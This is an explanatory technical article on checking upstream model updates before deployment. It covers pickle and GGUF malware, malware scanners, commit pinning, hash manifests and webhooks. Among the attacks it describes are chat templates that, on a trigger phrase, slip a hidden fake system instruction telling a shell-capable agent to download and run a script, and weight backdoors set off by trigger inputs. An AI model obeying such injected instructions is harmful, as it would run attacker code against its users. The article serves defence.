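# Scanning model updates before deployment and detecting unexpected changes to upstream weights

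## What a model update contains and where a pipeline can check it

Scanning a model update means checking a new version of a machine-learning model before deploying it. Many teams deploy models they did not train. They download the files from a public hub such as Hugging Face, or send requests to a hosted API, where another company runs the model. In both cases, someone outside the team can change the model without telling anyone. To know what it is running, a team has to detect upstream changes and check each update before release.

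The upstream repository is where a team gets its model. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is the series of automated steps that builds, tests and releases the team's software each time something changes. A gate is a pipeline step that blocks an update when a check fails.

A team might run a support assistant on an open language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Every night, a build job fetches whatever the upstream repository holds under the name "main", packages it with the team's own code and releases the result. Nobody on the team has to approve the release, because the team hasn't changed anything itself. If an upstream maintainer uploads new files in the evening, customers are using them the next morning. This is convenient, and will probably do no harm for months.

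### What the folder holds

The nightly job downloads a folder of files. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The other files are much smaller, but several of them can do as much damage as the weights. Any file that ships with a model counts as a model artifact.

| Artifact | Usual names | What it holds | Can it run code or steer the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, `pytorch_model.bin`, `*.gguf` | The numbers learned in training | Determines behaviour; can also run code if the format is pickle |
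| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Number of layers, other architecture settings, defaults for generating text | No code of its own, but a wrong value breaks or shifts the output |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Rules that split text into numbered pieces | No code of its own, but a changed rule changes the model's input |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in another file | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Runs before every reply and can add instructions |
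| Python files | `modeling_*.py`, `tokenizer.py` | Code for designs that the standard library lacks | Yes, with the user's own privileges |

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that developers ship Python files with a model's weights when a configuration file cannot describe its design, such as a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word positions. When a user loads such a model with `trust_remote_code=True`, Hugging Face's transformers library imports that code and runs it with the same rights as any other program the user starts. The study covers around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Some well-known models include custom code too, among them DeepSeek-R1, the study's worked example.

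A chat template can carry an attack even when it has no access to the operating system. The software that runs the model passes the conversation through the template before each reply, and C++ runtimes use a restricted engine that keeps the template away from the operating system. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that check the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it is present, insert a fake system instruction for an agent with shell access to download and run a script. The inserted text never appears in the chat window.

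Weights come in several formats, and the format determines whether merely loading them is dangerous. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader runs to rebuild objects. Through a method called `__reduce__`, an object can specify which function Python should call to rebuild it, so an attacker who writes the file can choose that function and doesn't need a bug in the loader. The Python documentation, as quoted by the Linux news site LWN, warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." In the Hugging Face data that Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) gathered in November 2023 for *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, extensions that usually mean pickle (.bin, .pth, .pt, .pkl and .ckpt) made up about 81 percent of the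 listed model files, and safetensors 8 percent. That count is old. The hub held some 380,000 models then, and Siddiq and colleagues put the number at around 2.1 million in January 2026.

Safetensors is the replacement that Hugging Face designed. According to its specification, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a JSON header, which lists each tensor (a named array of numbers) with its data type, its shape and where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the numbers. The listed tensors must cover that part without gaps, so nobody can hide a second file between them. Loading a safetensors file runs no code. But the format does not check the numbers themselves, which the specification notes may include infinities and NaN ("not a number", the mark of a failed calculation), so a valid file can still contain a ruined or malicious model.

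GGUF is a file format for running language models locally with programs such as llama.cpp. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts everything in one file, which contains a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors and the weights. The metadata can include both the tokenizer and the chat template, so editing only the template changes the hash of the whole file, which can be many gigabytes, even though the weights are the same. Conversion to GGUF often involves quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, so under the specification the weights need only be close or identical to the originals. Loaders also ignore anything after the last tensor. Düzgün found a Windows trojan in that space. The safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting files with leftover bytes.

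### How a hub stores a model

Hugging Face's *Repositories* explains that models on the hub are Git repositories. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Each time a maintainer saves a set of changes, Git records a commit, which contains a snapshot of all the files, the author, a message and a link to the previous commit. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* likens a commit to a "revision" of the project. Git computes a 40-character name for each commit, called the commit hash. A maintainer can commit directly to the main branch or open a pull request, which is a proposal that others can review first.

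A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work, so "main" moves whenever somebody adds a commit to that branch. A tag is a name that a maintainer attaches to one commit, typically to mark a release such as v1.0. A maintainer with the right permissions can later delete the tag and attach the same name to a different commit. Branches and tags are therefore both mutable references, meaning that the files behind a name can change while the name stays the same. Tags are also rare. Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases in a little over 550 of some 380,000 models, about one in 700, so a team that wanted to follow numbered releases would usually find none.

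The same study shows part of the commit history of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model the same size as the one in the example, and it includes edits to the README as well as changes to the tokenizer and `config.json`. Across the whole hub, the study counted 184,631 edits to `config.json`, 137,669 to `pytorch_model.bin` and 137,196 to `tokenizer_config.json`. These figures seem to include first uploads, since `.gitattributes`, which the hub creates along with a repository, accounts for 381,570 edits, roughly one per model. They therefore don't establish how often weights change after people have started to use them, which is what a deploying team would most like to know.

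Git handles very large files poorly, so Hugging Face keeps a small pointer file in the repository and stores the data remotely. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the real file's size and SHA-256 hash. A build job can therefore detect a change to 16 gigabytes of weights by reading a few lines of text.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file scrambles the whole hash, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If tonight's weights have the same hash as the weights a team examined last month, the two files are, for all practical purposes, identical. A commit hash covers the whole repository, because Git computes it from the contents of every file, including pointers. However, Git has traditionally used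 SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. This is one reason to also keep a manifest, which lists the model's files with a SHA-256 hash of each.

A matching hash shows only that the file is identical to the one used to compute the reference hash. It doesn't show who made the file or whether the original was sound. If the reference hash comes from the upstream pointer, an intruder who can replace the weights can replace the pointer in the same commit, so a match shows only that the download arrived intact. This check still helps against one of the attackers in Siddiq and colleagues' threat model, who tampers with a mirror or a local cache while the upstream repository stays clean. Comparing the file with the upstream hash would expose that tampering. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because one altered bit and an entirely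 different model both produce unrelated hashes.

### Where a gate can stand

The earliest place for a gate is the pull request in the team's own code. If the team writes the model's commit hash into a configuration file (later sections call this pinning), it has to edit the hash to move to a new version, and checks can run on the new files before anyone merges the edit. The nightly job in the example follows main instead of a pinned commit, so the model changes without a pull request and a gate there never runs.

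Some organisations keep an internal registry, a store of approved artifacts from which every build must draw. Checking models as they enter the registry covers all teams. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a post by a company that sells such registries, gives a short rule that rejects any Hugging Face model unless the hub's own security scan is complete and returned "SAFE". The rule takes almost no compute to run, but it relies on the hub's scanner to detect any problems.

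Before deployment, the pipeline can load the finished build in isolation and test it, and it can also run file scanners. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*, the manual for a scanner called ModelAudit, includes a sample script that stops the build if the scanner returns a nonzero code. A return code of 1 means findings, and 2 means that the scan failed or was inconclusive. The script is stricter than the manual's own advice, which is to review findings but not necessarily block the release. Each team has to decide which results should stop its build, because people soon switch off a check that blocks on every warning, and letting inconclusive scans through means accepting files that nobody has checked.

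The last place to check is after release, when a recurring job can rescan the deployed files with newer rules and compare the upstream repository with the hashes the team recorded. Upstream files can change after they pass the first check. Düzgün reports that an uploader called Mir2k published two models containing the trojan and days later, on 26 November 2026, rewrote their chat templates so that the models would output a request to run the command that unpacks it. If this one researcher's account is right, a template check on the day of upload would have passed, and a team that rebuilt nightly from main would have pulled in the hostile version within a day.

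A team using a hosted API has no model files to scan, so it can only test the model's answers, before release and on a schedule.

### Five things a new commit can mean

When the nightly job finds a new commit hash on main, the maintainers may only have uploaded the same weights in another format. Castaño and colleagues list a commit titled "Safetensor added. Use this.", which added a safetensors file to the repository of a compressed Vicuna model. A conversion like that changes only the file format if it keeps the precision, but if it rounds the weights, the model has changed slightly and somebody should test it.

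The change may also be an ordinary improvement, such as retrained weights, a corrected tokenizer or faster code. Another commit on the list, "Update quantized gemm kernel", edits a Python file in a version of ChatGLM2-6B and does not appear malicious. Some commit titles are less informative, such as "Upload folder using huggingface_hub" for MPT-7B. A change that the maintainers consider an improvement can still break a product that depended on the old behaviour.

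The third possibility is an accident, such as an incomplete upload, a tokenizer from the wrong model, or a tensor full of NaN values. Malware scanners won't detect these faults because they involve no malicious code, but they can make the assistant produce nonsense after the update is deployed.

An update can also contain added malicious code. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account and uploads a modified model to a repository that people already trust. The repository's download count and verified badge are genuine, which makes users more willing to let the code run. Such attacks appear rare. Düzgün's scan of 3,273,389 public repositories found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them, though the scan covered only what one tool could recognise in one format.

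Finally, someone may have changed the model's behaviour by altering its weights. The file names, format and tensor shapes stay the same, but some of the eight billion numbers are different. The model may then answer certain questions differently for everyone, or it may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. A poisoned chat template has a similar effect on the model's behaviour, but it works through added code, which a scanner can read.

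The commit hash changes in all five cases, but the right response ranges from doing nothing to taking the assistant offline. There are four views on what should let an update through. The first is that the pipeline should scan every file for code that could attack the machine, because malicious code is the danger that has had real victims. The second is that the team should pin the exact files by hash, ask for a signature from whoever produced them, and treat any unannounced change as suspect. The third is that the team should inspect the weights themselves, since a correctly signed file with no code in it can still hold a backdoor. The fourth is that the team should judge the update by behaviour, asking the old and new models the same questions and comparing the answers.

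## The case for scanning every file for malicious code

Companies that build file scanners, including Protect AI (now part of Palo Alto Networks), JFrog and Promptfoo, argue that a program can often find malicious code in a file just by reading it. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Promptfoo engineer Yash Chhabria recalls an earlier job at Databricks, where teams took models from public registries, loaded them with PyTorch and treated them as inert data.

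Scanning is fast. According to Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan*, the company's open-source scanner takes seconds on most models and less than a few minutes on some of the largest language models. A scanner checks a file's contents regardless of who uploaded it, so it can still work when an intruder has hijacked a respected maintainer's account. The scan happens before anything loads the file, so any malicious code has not yet had a chance to run. Protect AI says it built a separate tool because ordinary antivirus software doesn't detect these attacks.

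### How a static scan reads a pickle

A static scan reads a file without loading or running it. In a PyTorch model, the scanner first has to find the pickle, because files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth are usually ZIP archives with the pickle inside. The extension alone doesn't reliably identify the format, so JFrog's scanner, Xray, also checks the file's header, as JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains.

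Next, the scanner turns the pickle into a readable list of instructions, which Python's standard library can do with a tool called pickletools. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanner that used pickletools and was run on a mirror of Hugging Face. The instructions add values to a stack and take them off. GLOBAL imports a function or class by name and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. Harmless models also use both instructions to rebuild tensors, so the scanner needs the name of each import. In newer pickles, the module and function names are separate strings, and the scanner has to work out which two would be on top of the stack when the import happens.

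The list of imports might contain `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, a PyTorch function that turns stored numbers back into a tensor. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) gives it as an example of an import that Hugging Face considers less likely to be malicious. If the list also contains `posix.system`, loading the file would fetch the function that passes a line of text to the operating system's shell. No model needs that function to rebuild its weights. Promptfoo shows its scanner, ModelAudit, reporting this import as a critical finding, with the position in the file and an explanation that the module gives direct access to operating-system functions.

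The scanner tells the two imports apart by checking them against a list. It flags any function on a denylist of known dangerous functions, or any function missing from an allowlist of those that models legitimately need. ModelScan and PickleScan, the scanner behind Hugging Face's pickle check, use denylists, while Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, checks imports against an allowlist of trusted machine-learning libraries. An attacker can get past a denylist by using a dangerous function that isn't on it (a later section covers how often this works). Scanners that use an allowlist also stop harmless models whenever a model's library uses a function that nobody has approved.

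Some functions are hard to place on either list. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name, so an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary models use it all the time. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses in model files and found no malicious use when they looked at the arguments.

MalHug therefore checks more than names. When it finds an unsafe instruction, it uses Fickling to decompile the pickle into something close to Python source code and extracts the arguments of suspicious calls. In one repository, MustEr/gpt2-elite, an argument was an entire Python script. MalHug then traces how data moves through the extracted code. Programs commonly read environment variables, which often hold passwords, and make web requests, but code that sends those variables to an outside server is probably stealing them. MalHug also matches known text patterns, such as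 shell commands that open a remote connection. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner also parses any code it finds in the weights, because such code isn't always malicious.

### Checks for other formats

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can wrap any Python function as part of a model. Keras's HDF5 files describe the model's design in JSON, which MalHug searches for Lambda layers. They store the function itself as compiled Python, which MalHug decompiles into readable source. Zhao and colleagues counted 72 uses of Lambda layers and 15 models that used them maliciously, which makes a Lambda layer a much better warning sign than `getattr`.

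TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, some of which read or write files. A scanner can parse the graph and search for operations such as ReadFile and WriteFile. MalHug found 35 uses of these operations and flagged them without further analysis, since they can't directly run system commands. But an operation's name alone is weak evidence of an attack. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested ModelAudit on four published TensorFlow attacks. It flagged all four because they contained operations for saving and restoring checkpoints, and it produced the same findings on harmless models with those operations.

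Some models arrive as ZIP or TAR archives. If the name of an entry begins with `../`, an unpacking program that doesn't check names will write the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over one of the pipeline's own scripts. A scanner can catch this attack, called path traversal, by reading the names before anything unpacks the archive. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists a check for it among four detection modules added since October 2024 to Guardian, the company's commercial scanner. ModelAudit also looks for symbolic links that lead out of the folder and for small archives that expand until they fill the disk.

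Programs for Windows, Linux and macOS begin with recognisable bytes, so a scanner can search a weight file for hidden executables. It has to check more than these first few bytes, because they can also occur by chance. A Windows program starts with the letters MZ, and that pair would appear about 240,000 times in 16 gigabytes of random data.

In a GGUF file, the scanner can use the tensor table to find where the last tensor ends and flag anything after it except a little padding. This would expose a trojan like the one Düzgün found. The scanner can also read the chat template as code. The *ModelAudit* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a scanner for Jinja2, the language of these templates. A template written to access Python's internals is easier to spot than one that inserts a misleading instruction in plain English, because the instruction is only text and the template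 engine handles it normally.

ModelAudit also searches weights and metadata for API keys, tokens and passwords. A leaked key mostly endangers whoever published the model, so this check is most useful to teams that upload their own fine-tuned versions.

### Loading the model in isolation

A static scan has to recognise an attack from its code. A dynamic scan loads or runs the model in isolation and records what it does, so disguising the code doesn't help an attacker if the code still opens a connection or starts a program.

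Casey and colleagues loaded models in a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. They recorded Python function calls during loading. They also used strace, a Linux tool, to record system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. They needed both records because much of a loading library is compiled code that Python's tracing can't follow. They searched these records for a short list of calls, including `connect`, which opens a network connection, and `execve`, which starts a program.

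This flagged 86 model files, of which 72 were harmless. In each of those 72, the program had opened a network socket on its own machine and closed it immediately, probably to test that networking worked. Loading a model can produce thousands of system calls, and very few are suspicious by themselves.

RE-MOAT, a newer scanner, tries to define suspicious behaviour more precisely. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They specified what a model should do while loading, answering and training, and the tool reports anything else. They ran it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and on a set of known exploits, and observed no false alarms and no missed attacks on the host machine. Other teams have yet to repeat the developers' test.

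Ali and Case built ModelShield, which traces each system call back to the model operation that caused it. The tool wraps functions such as `torch.load` so that each call sets a label. A small program inside the Linux kernel then attaches that label to every system call that follows, including calls from any programs the model starts. ModelShield compares the sequence of system calls with 195 patterns. One pattern for stolen credentials requires the model to open a private key, read it, connect to an outside address and send data over that same connection, so reading the key alone doesn't trigger an alarm. ModelShield also runs the model on a made-up input, because some payloads run only when somebody uses the model. This was true of 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

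They also timed the tools, leaving out the time to download each model:

| Tool | Version tested | Method | Median time per model | 90% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.1.11 | Static | 0.06 s | 0.08 s |
| PickleScan | 1.0.4 | Static | 0.07 s | 4.08 s |
| ModelScan | 0.8.8 | Static | 2.33 s | 4.46 s |
| ModelAudit | 0.2.45 | Static | 2.45 s | 11.05 s |
| ModelShield | – | Dynamic | 12.34 s | 35.47 s |

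Twelve seconds matters little in a nightly job. The setup is a bigger burden, since a dynamic scan needs an isolated machine, permission to install probes in the kernel and the right libraries for each model. Ali and Case kept five ready-made Python environments for this, and capped each file at 5 gigabytes and each run at five minutes. A dynamic scan also detects only code that runs. It would miss a Windows payload on a Linux test machine, or one set to activate after the test, although a static scan could find either in the file. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scan.

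### What large scans have found

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for over three months on a mirror of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their list from 12 July 2024 contained 760,999 models, and they could access and analyse 705,991 of them. They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800, with 76 in pickle formats and 15 in Keras. These were uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. One account, star23, uploaded ten of them and labelled them "for research use", although they opened working connections to outside servers that gave whoever was at the other end control of the machine.

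Casey and colleagues' tracer found 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about one in 930, a much higher rate than MalHug's. Nine opened a backdoor. The other five look like experiments: three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". To check for misses, the researchers examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found nothing malicious. They studied the most downloaded repositories as of March 2024 and counted files, while MalHug's figures count models, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Almost the same backdoor program appears in both papers, which suggests that some uploads were counted in both.

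The most recent figures come from Ali and Case, who scanned 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They found none among another 40,000 models from two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among 224,164 models. They single out only four of these 146 models as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a command that gave an outside server control of the machine. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. Comparing the expected file size with the actual one would have raised suspicion without a malware scanner.

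So malicious files do exist but are uncommon, and many of those found come from people testing what they can get away with. These rates are also for new uploads from anyone with an account, so a team that follows one established repository probably faces a much lower risk on any given night. Supporters of scanning can reply that it's worth spending a few seconds to keep a stranger from running commands on the build server, and they are right if the time a scan takes is the only drawback.

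### What Hugging Face scans and what a user sees

Hugging Face runs every file in a repository through a malware scanner at each commit, so a team gets some scanning for free (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Digregorio and colleagues list the tools: the antivirus program ClamAV, VirusTotal, Hugging Face's own check of pickle imports, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal, the newest of these, announced the collaboration in October 2025 and said it was adding support for specialised tools such as PickleScan and ModelScan (VirusTotal, 2025). Hugging Face also scans for leaked secrets.

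Hugging Face's repository pages can mark files as "ok" or "infected", and they warn visitors if any file is unsafe. If a file has neither badge, Hugging Face says the scan may be waiting, still running or broken. For pickles, the page also lists the imports and colours them by risk. Casey and colleagues describe red for functions such as `exec` and `eval`, and yellow, orange or grey for imports less likely to be malicious. The page also shows reports from Protect AI and JFrog, and the scanners don't always agree. JFrog says that Hugging Face can mark a model as dangerous when its own Xray scanner doesn't, and the other way round.

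All of this helps a person who looks at the page, but the nightly job in the example only downloads files. It has to request the scan results itself, as Cloudsmith's rule does, or run its own scan.

### Building the gate

The job can first download the new revision to a quarantine area, where no build or server can load it, and move the files to the team's registry only after they pass. On most nights, it can scan only the files whose hashes don't match an approved version.

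Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration* also recommends scanning changed files in a pull request, scanning everything when the team merges it, and running a full audit every day or week. However, its sample script for pull requests selects changed files by extension. The list includes .bin, .safetensors and .gguf but not .py, .json or .jinja, so a new chat template in a separate file would never reach the scanner. The script also looks for changes in the team's own Git repository. If the team keeps only a commit hash there, an update changes one line of text and the script finds no model files. Comparing upstream file hashes avoids both problems.

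The scan itself takes one command. These come from the tools' documentation:

```
modelscan -p /PATH_TO/YOUR_MODEL
modelaudit ./models/ --strict --format json --output results.json
jf malicious-scan --working-dirs="./models" --format=json
```

The JSON output lets a later step read the findings. ModelAudit and JFrog can also write SARIF, a standard format that GitHub can display next to a team's code. With `--strict`, ModelAudit scans all file types and fails on warnings as well as critical findings. The JFrog command is still in beta and requires an AI Catalog licence, according to JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models*.

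Ali and Case tested ModelAudit 0.2.45, which PyPI's *recent updates for modelaudit* (2026) dates to 3 May 2026. Promptfoo's samples install ModelAudit without naming a version, so the scanner can change unexpectedly, just as the model can. A team should pin the version and update it deliberately.

The gate also has to fail closed, which means it blocks the update whenever the scan doesn't finish. ModelAudit stops after five minutes by default, and Promptfoo suggests allowing 30 minutes for models of 8 gigabytes or more, so a scan of the assistant's 16 gigabytes could easily time out. The scanner then returns code 2, which the gate must not treat as a pass. PyPI's *modelaudit-picklescan* describes a version of the pickle scanner that reports separately whether the scan finished and what it found, so that a timeout or an unreadable file can't come back as clean. The sample in Palo Alto Networks'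 *How to Integrate Prisma AIRS Model Scanning in CI CD Pipeline* stops the build on any reported violation or unexpected error, and the pipeline keeps the report whether or not the build stops.

Promptfoo's pull-request sample is less strict. It puts `|| true` after the scan command, which discards the exit code, and a later step determines whether the check passes by counting errors in the saved reports. If one scan crashes before writing its report while others finish, its failure isn't counted. The script also names each report after the scanned file but leaves out the folder, so files with the same name overwrite each other's reports. A team that copies this script should remove `|| true` and give each report a unique name. It should also run `modelaudit doctor --show-failed`, which lists scanners that can't work because a library is missing.

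False alarms are harder to fix. Chhabria reports that Promptfoo tested ModelAudit on thousands of real models without a false alarm, but when Ali and Case ran it on a public test set, it flagged 91 of 252 harmless models. They also ran all four static scanners on 10,000 models from their large scan. Together the scanners flagged 565, but manual review confirmed only eight as malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each real find.

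A deploying team has an advantage over a hub because it sees the same model repeatedly. Someone can review and record the model's imports once, and the gate can then flag only new ones. If a language model has needed the same few PyTorch functions for a year and an update imports a networking module, the change is worth reviewing even if that module isn't on the denylist.

Files need to be scanned more than once because scanners' rules change. In early 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a way to run code by loading a file in Keras's supposedly safe .keras format. Digregorio and colleagues recount that Hugging Face then added new rules from Protect AI, while other scanners on the hub still didn't flag the attack weeks later. A stored model can therefore fail a new scan even if the file hasn't changed. JFrog rescans public models every few hours, and Promptfoo's sample schedule runs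 a full audit every Sunday. A team that reuses scan results should record the scanner version next to each file hash, and scan again when the version changes. If a model in production fails a rescan, returning it to quarantine only prevents further loads. The malicious code may already have run, so the team also has to replace every password and key that the machine could access.

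## The case for pinning, signing and watching the upstream repository

A malware scanner has to recognise an attack, and it can miss one or raise a false alarm. Comparing hashes only requires checking whether a file matches the approved version. Advocates of this approach want the pipeline to check each file's identity first, load only approved files, and hold any others until a person or another check has reviewed them.

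*Silent Injection*, by Luke Hinds and Fabian Kammel, describes an attack in which an intruder who steals a maintainer's password, or a maintainer who turns hostile, replaces a trusted model under its usual name. Code that loads the model by name then loads the replacement without any error. Hinds created Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, and Kammel is an independent security researcher.

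### Pinning to a commit hash

Pinning means loading a model by its hash instead of by a name that can move. In Hugging Face's transformers library it takes one extra argument:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

COMMIT = "8c1e5b7a90d24f6631ba0e7d5c2f98a4b36d1e07"

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("org/model", revision=COMMIT)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("org/model", revision=COMMIT)
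```

The library fetches the newest commit on main if `revision` is omitted or set to `"main"`. Setting `revision="v1.0.0"` is only a little better, because a maintainer can move a tag to a different commit. A commit hash always identifies the same files, because Git computes it from them.

It's best to write out all 40 characters of the commit hash. A shortened hash usually works, but it could later match a second commit or a branch with the same name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also recommends pinning, but its sample code uses only 16 characters.

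A pin covers only the call it appears in. The tokenizer needs its own, as in the sample, and so does each dataset or single file the program downloads. Custom Python code is easier to overlook. A model's configuration can refer to code in a different repository, which transformers pins through a separate argument, `code_revision`, that defaults to main. A team that pins the weights but forgets this argument may still run new code every night.

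Pinned code can also fetch something that isn't pinned. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI model and told users to run a script named `loader.py`. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script looked up an address on a public text-sharing service and ran the command it found there, which eventually installed a program that steals passwords. The attackers could change that command at any time without changing the repository, so a team that had pinned the commit could have received different malware each time it ran the same `loader.py`. Pinning also doesn't protect a team that chooses the wrong repository. This one reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated the count.

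### How many projects pin

Very few public projects pin the models they download to a fixed revision. Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 projects that use the transformers library among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They used a program to search the source code of these projects for downloads from Hugging Face without a fixed revision. The program classed 1,618 projects as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe.

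That makes 97 percent unsafe. The survey's headline figure is 99 percent, which seems to include the partially safe ones. The program flagged 15,320 files, or about nine per project, across some 1,100 organisations.

These figures describe how people write public code and don't measure how often anyone exploits it. Many of the projects are probably libraries, tutorials or research code, where fetching the newest version is a reasonable default. A scan of source code alone may also miss a hash that a project reads from a settings file at runtime. Still, only two of the 1,668 projects were safe, too few for these objections to change the conclusion much. A company that copies its loading code from a public example will usually copy an unpinned call.

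Hinds and Kammel also added rule B615 to Bandit, an open-source tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code. The rule flags Hugging Face downloads that lack a secure revision, and a team can run it on every pull request with `bandit -r your_codebase/`. The check takes little compute because it reads the team's own code and never opens a model.

### Noticing that something has changed

A pin keeps upstream changes out of the build, but the team doesn't learn about them. If nobody checks the repository, the team misses, for example, fixes to the tokenizer or chat template, or the news that the hub has disabled the repository for carrying malware. So the pipeline needs a second job that watches the upstream repository and never deploys anything.

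The job compares the upstream repository with a manifest that the team writes when it approves a version. The manifest records the repository's name, the commit hash, and the size and SHA-256 hash of every file. It is worth adding the hub's internal IDs for the repository and its owner, a hash for each tensor, and the name of whoever approved the version. The team should keep the manifest in its own systems, where someone who controls the upstream repository can't edit it.

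Hugging Face's Python library, huggingface_hub, can get the current state of a repository without downloading the weights:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

info = HfApi().model_info("org/model", revision="main", files_metadata=True)
print(info.sha)
for f in info.siblings:
    print(f.rfilename, f.size, f.lfs.sha256 if f.lfs else f.blob_id)
```

The first line of output is the newest commit hash on main. If it matches the manifest, the job can stop. Otherwise, the remaining lines show which files differ. The hub supplies a SHA-256 hash for large files but gives Git's own identifier for small files kept directly in Git, so the job has to download the small files and compute their SHA-256 hashes itself. This is worth doing every time because these files are small and include the configuration and often the template.

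Polling like this once an hour takes almost no resources. A team can instead use a webhook, a message that the hub sends to an address the team has chosen whenever something happens in a watched repository. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, users can watch any repository, including other people's. When files change, the message lists each affected branch or tag with its old and new commit hashes. The old hash is empty if the branch or tag was just created, and the new one is empty if it was deleted. If a tag has two different hashes, someone has moved it to another commit, which shouldn't happen to a release tag.

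The webhook handler should respond only to changes on the branch or tag that the team follows, because new pull requests also trigger messages even though they change nothing on main. The hub can send a secret in a header with every message, and the handler should reject messages without it, or anyone who finds the address could send false alarms. The secret can also be part of the web address, but servers tend to log addresses, which could expose it. The hub treats disabling a repository as a configuration change, but the only setting its messages currently specify is whether the repository is private. For other configuration changes, the handler receives an empty object and should look up the repository's status.

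Each webhook can fire at most 1,000 times in 24 hours, and the team's server may be down when a message arrives. A daily poll catches any changes the webhook missed.

### From a changed hash to a decision

Most changes are dull, such as a corrected typo in a README, so the job should sort them before it bothers anyone.

| What differs from the manifest | Common reasons | What the job does |
|---|---|---|
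| The commit hash, but no file that the build loads | An edited README or licence | Records the new commit without an alert |
| Weight files, but no tensor | The maintainers split or merged files | Checks that no tensor is missing, then runs routine tests |
| Configuration, tokenizer or chat template | A correction, or an attempt to steer the model | Shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side |
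| Python files | New features, or added malicious code | Scans the files and asks for a code review |
| One or more tensors | Retraining, conversion, repair or tampering | Sends the update for inspection and behaviour tests |
| The owner or the repository's ID, or the approved commit is gone | A transfer, a deletion or a takeover | Stops all downloads and alerts someone at once |

In every row except the last, production keeps running the old pinned version. The job can download the new files to quarantine and open a pull request that updates the pinned commit hash and includes the list of differences. The new version doesn't reach customers until somebody merges the pull request.

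Castaño and colleagues' counts for the whole of Hugging Face allow a rough estimate of how many alerts this would produce. They recorded about 460,000 edits to `config.json`, `pytorch_model.bin` and `tokenizer_config.json` across some 380,000 models, or 1.2 per model. A team following twenty average models would see about 24 such edits over the models' whole lives, and the true number is lower because the count seems to include first uploads. But teams follow repositories that change more often than average. If theirs change ten times as often, and the models in the study were a year old on average, the team would see around 240 edits a year, or about one per working day, and several of those would often arrive in the same commit. One person could manage that, particularly if they handle only the first two rows of the table. A company with hundreds of models would need to put in substantial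 work.

### Why hash each tensor

A file hash shows only that something in the file has changed. For 16 gigabytes of weights that is often too crude, and the safetensors format makes it easy to be more precise. The header gives the position of every tensor, so a short program can hash each one separately:

```python
import hashlib, json, struct

def tensor_hashes(path):
    result = {}
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
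        length = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))[0]
        header = json.loads(f.read(length))
        for name, t in header.items():
            if name == "__metadata__":
                continue
            start, end = t["data_offsets"]
            f.seek(8 + length + start)
            h = hashlib.sha256(f"{t['dtype']} {t['shape']}".encode())
            h.update(f.read(end - start))
            result[name] = h.hexdigest()
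    return result
```

The program includes the data type and shape in each hash, because the same bytes mean different numbers under a different type.

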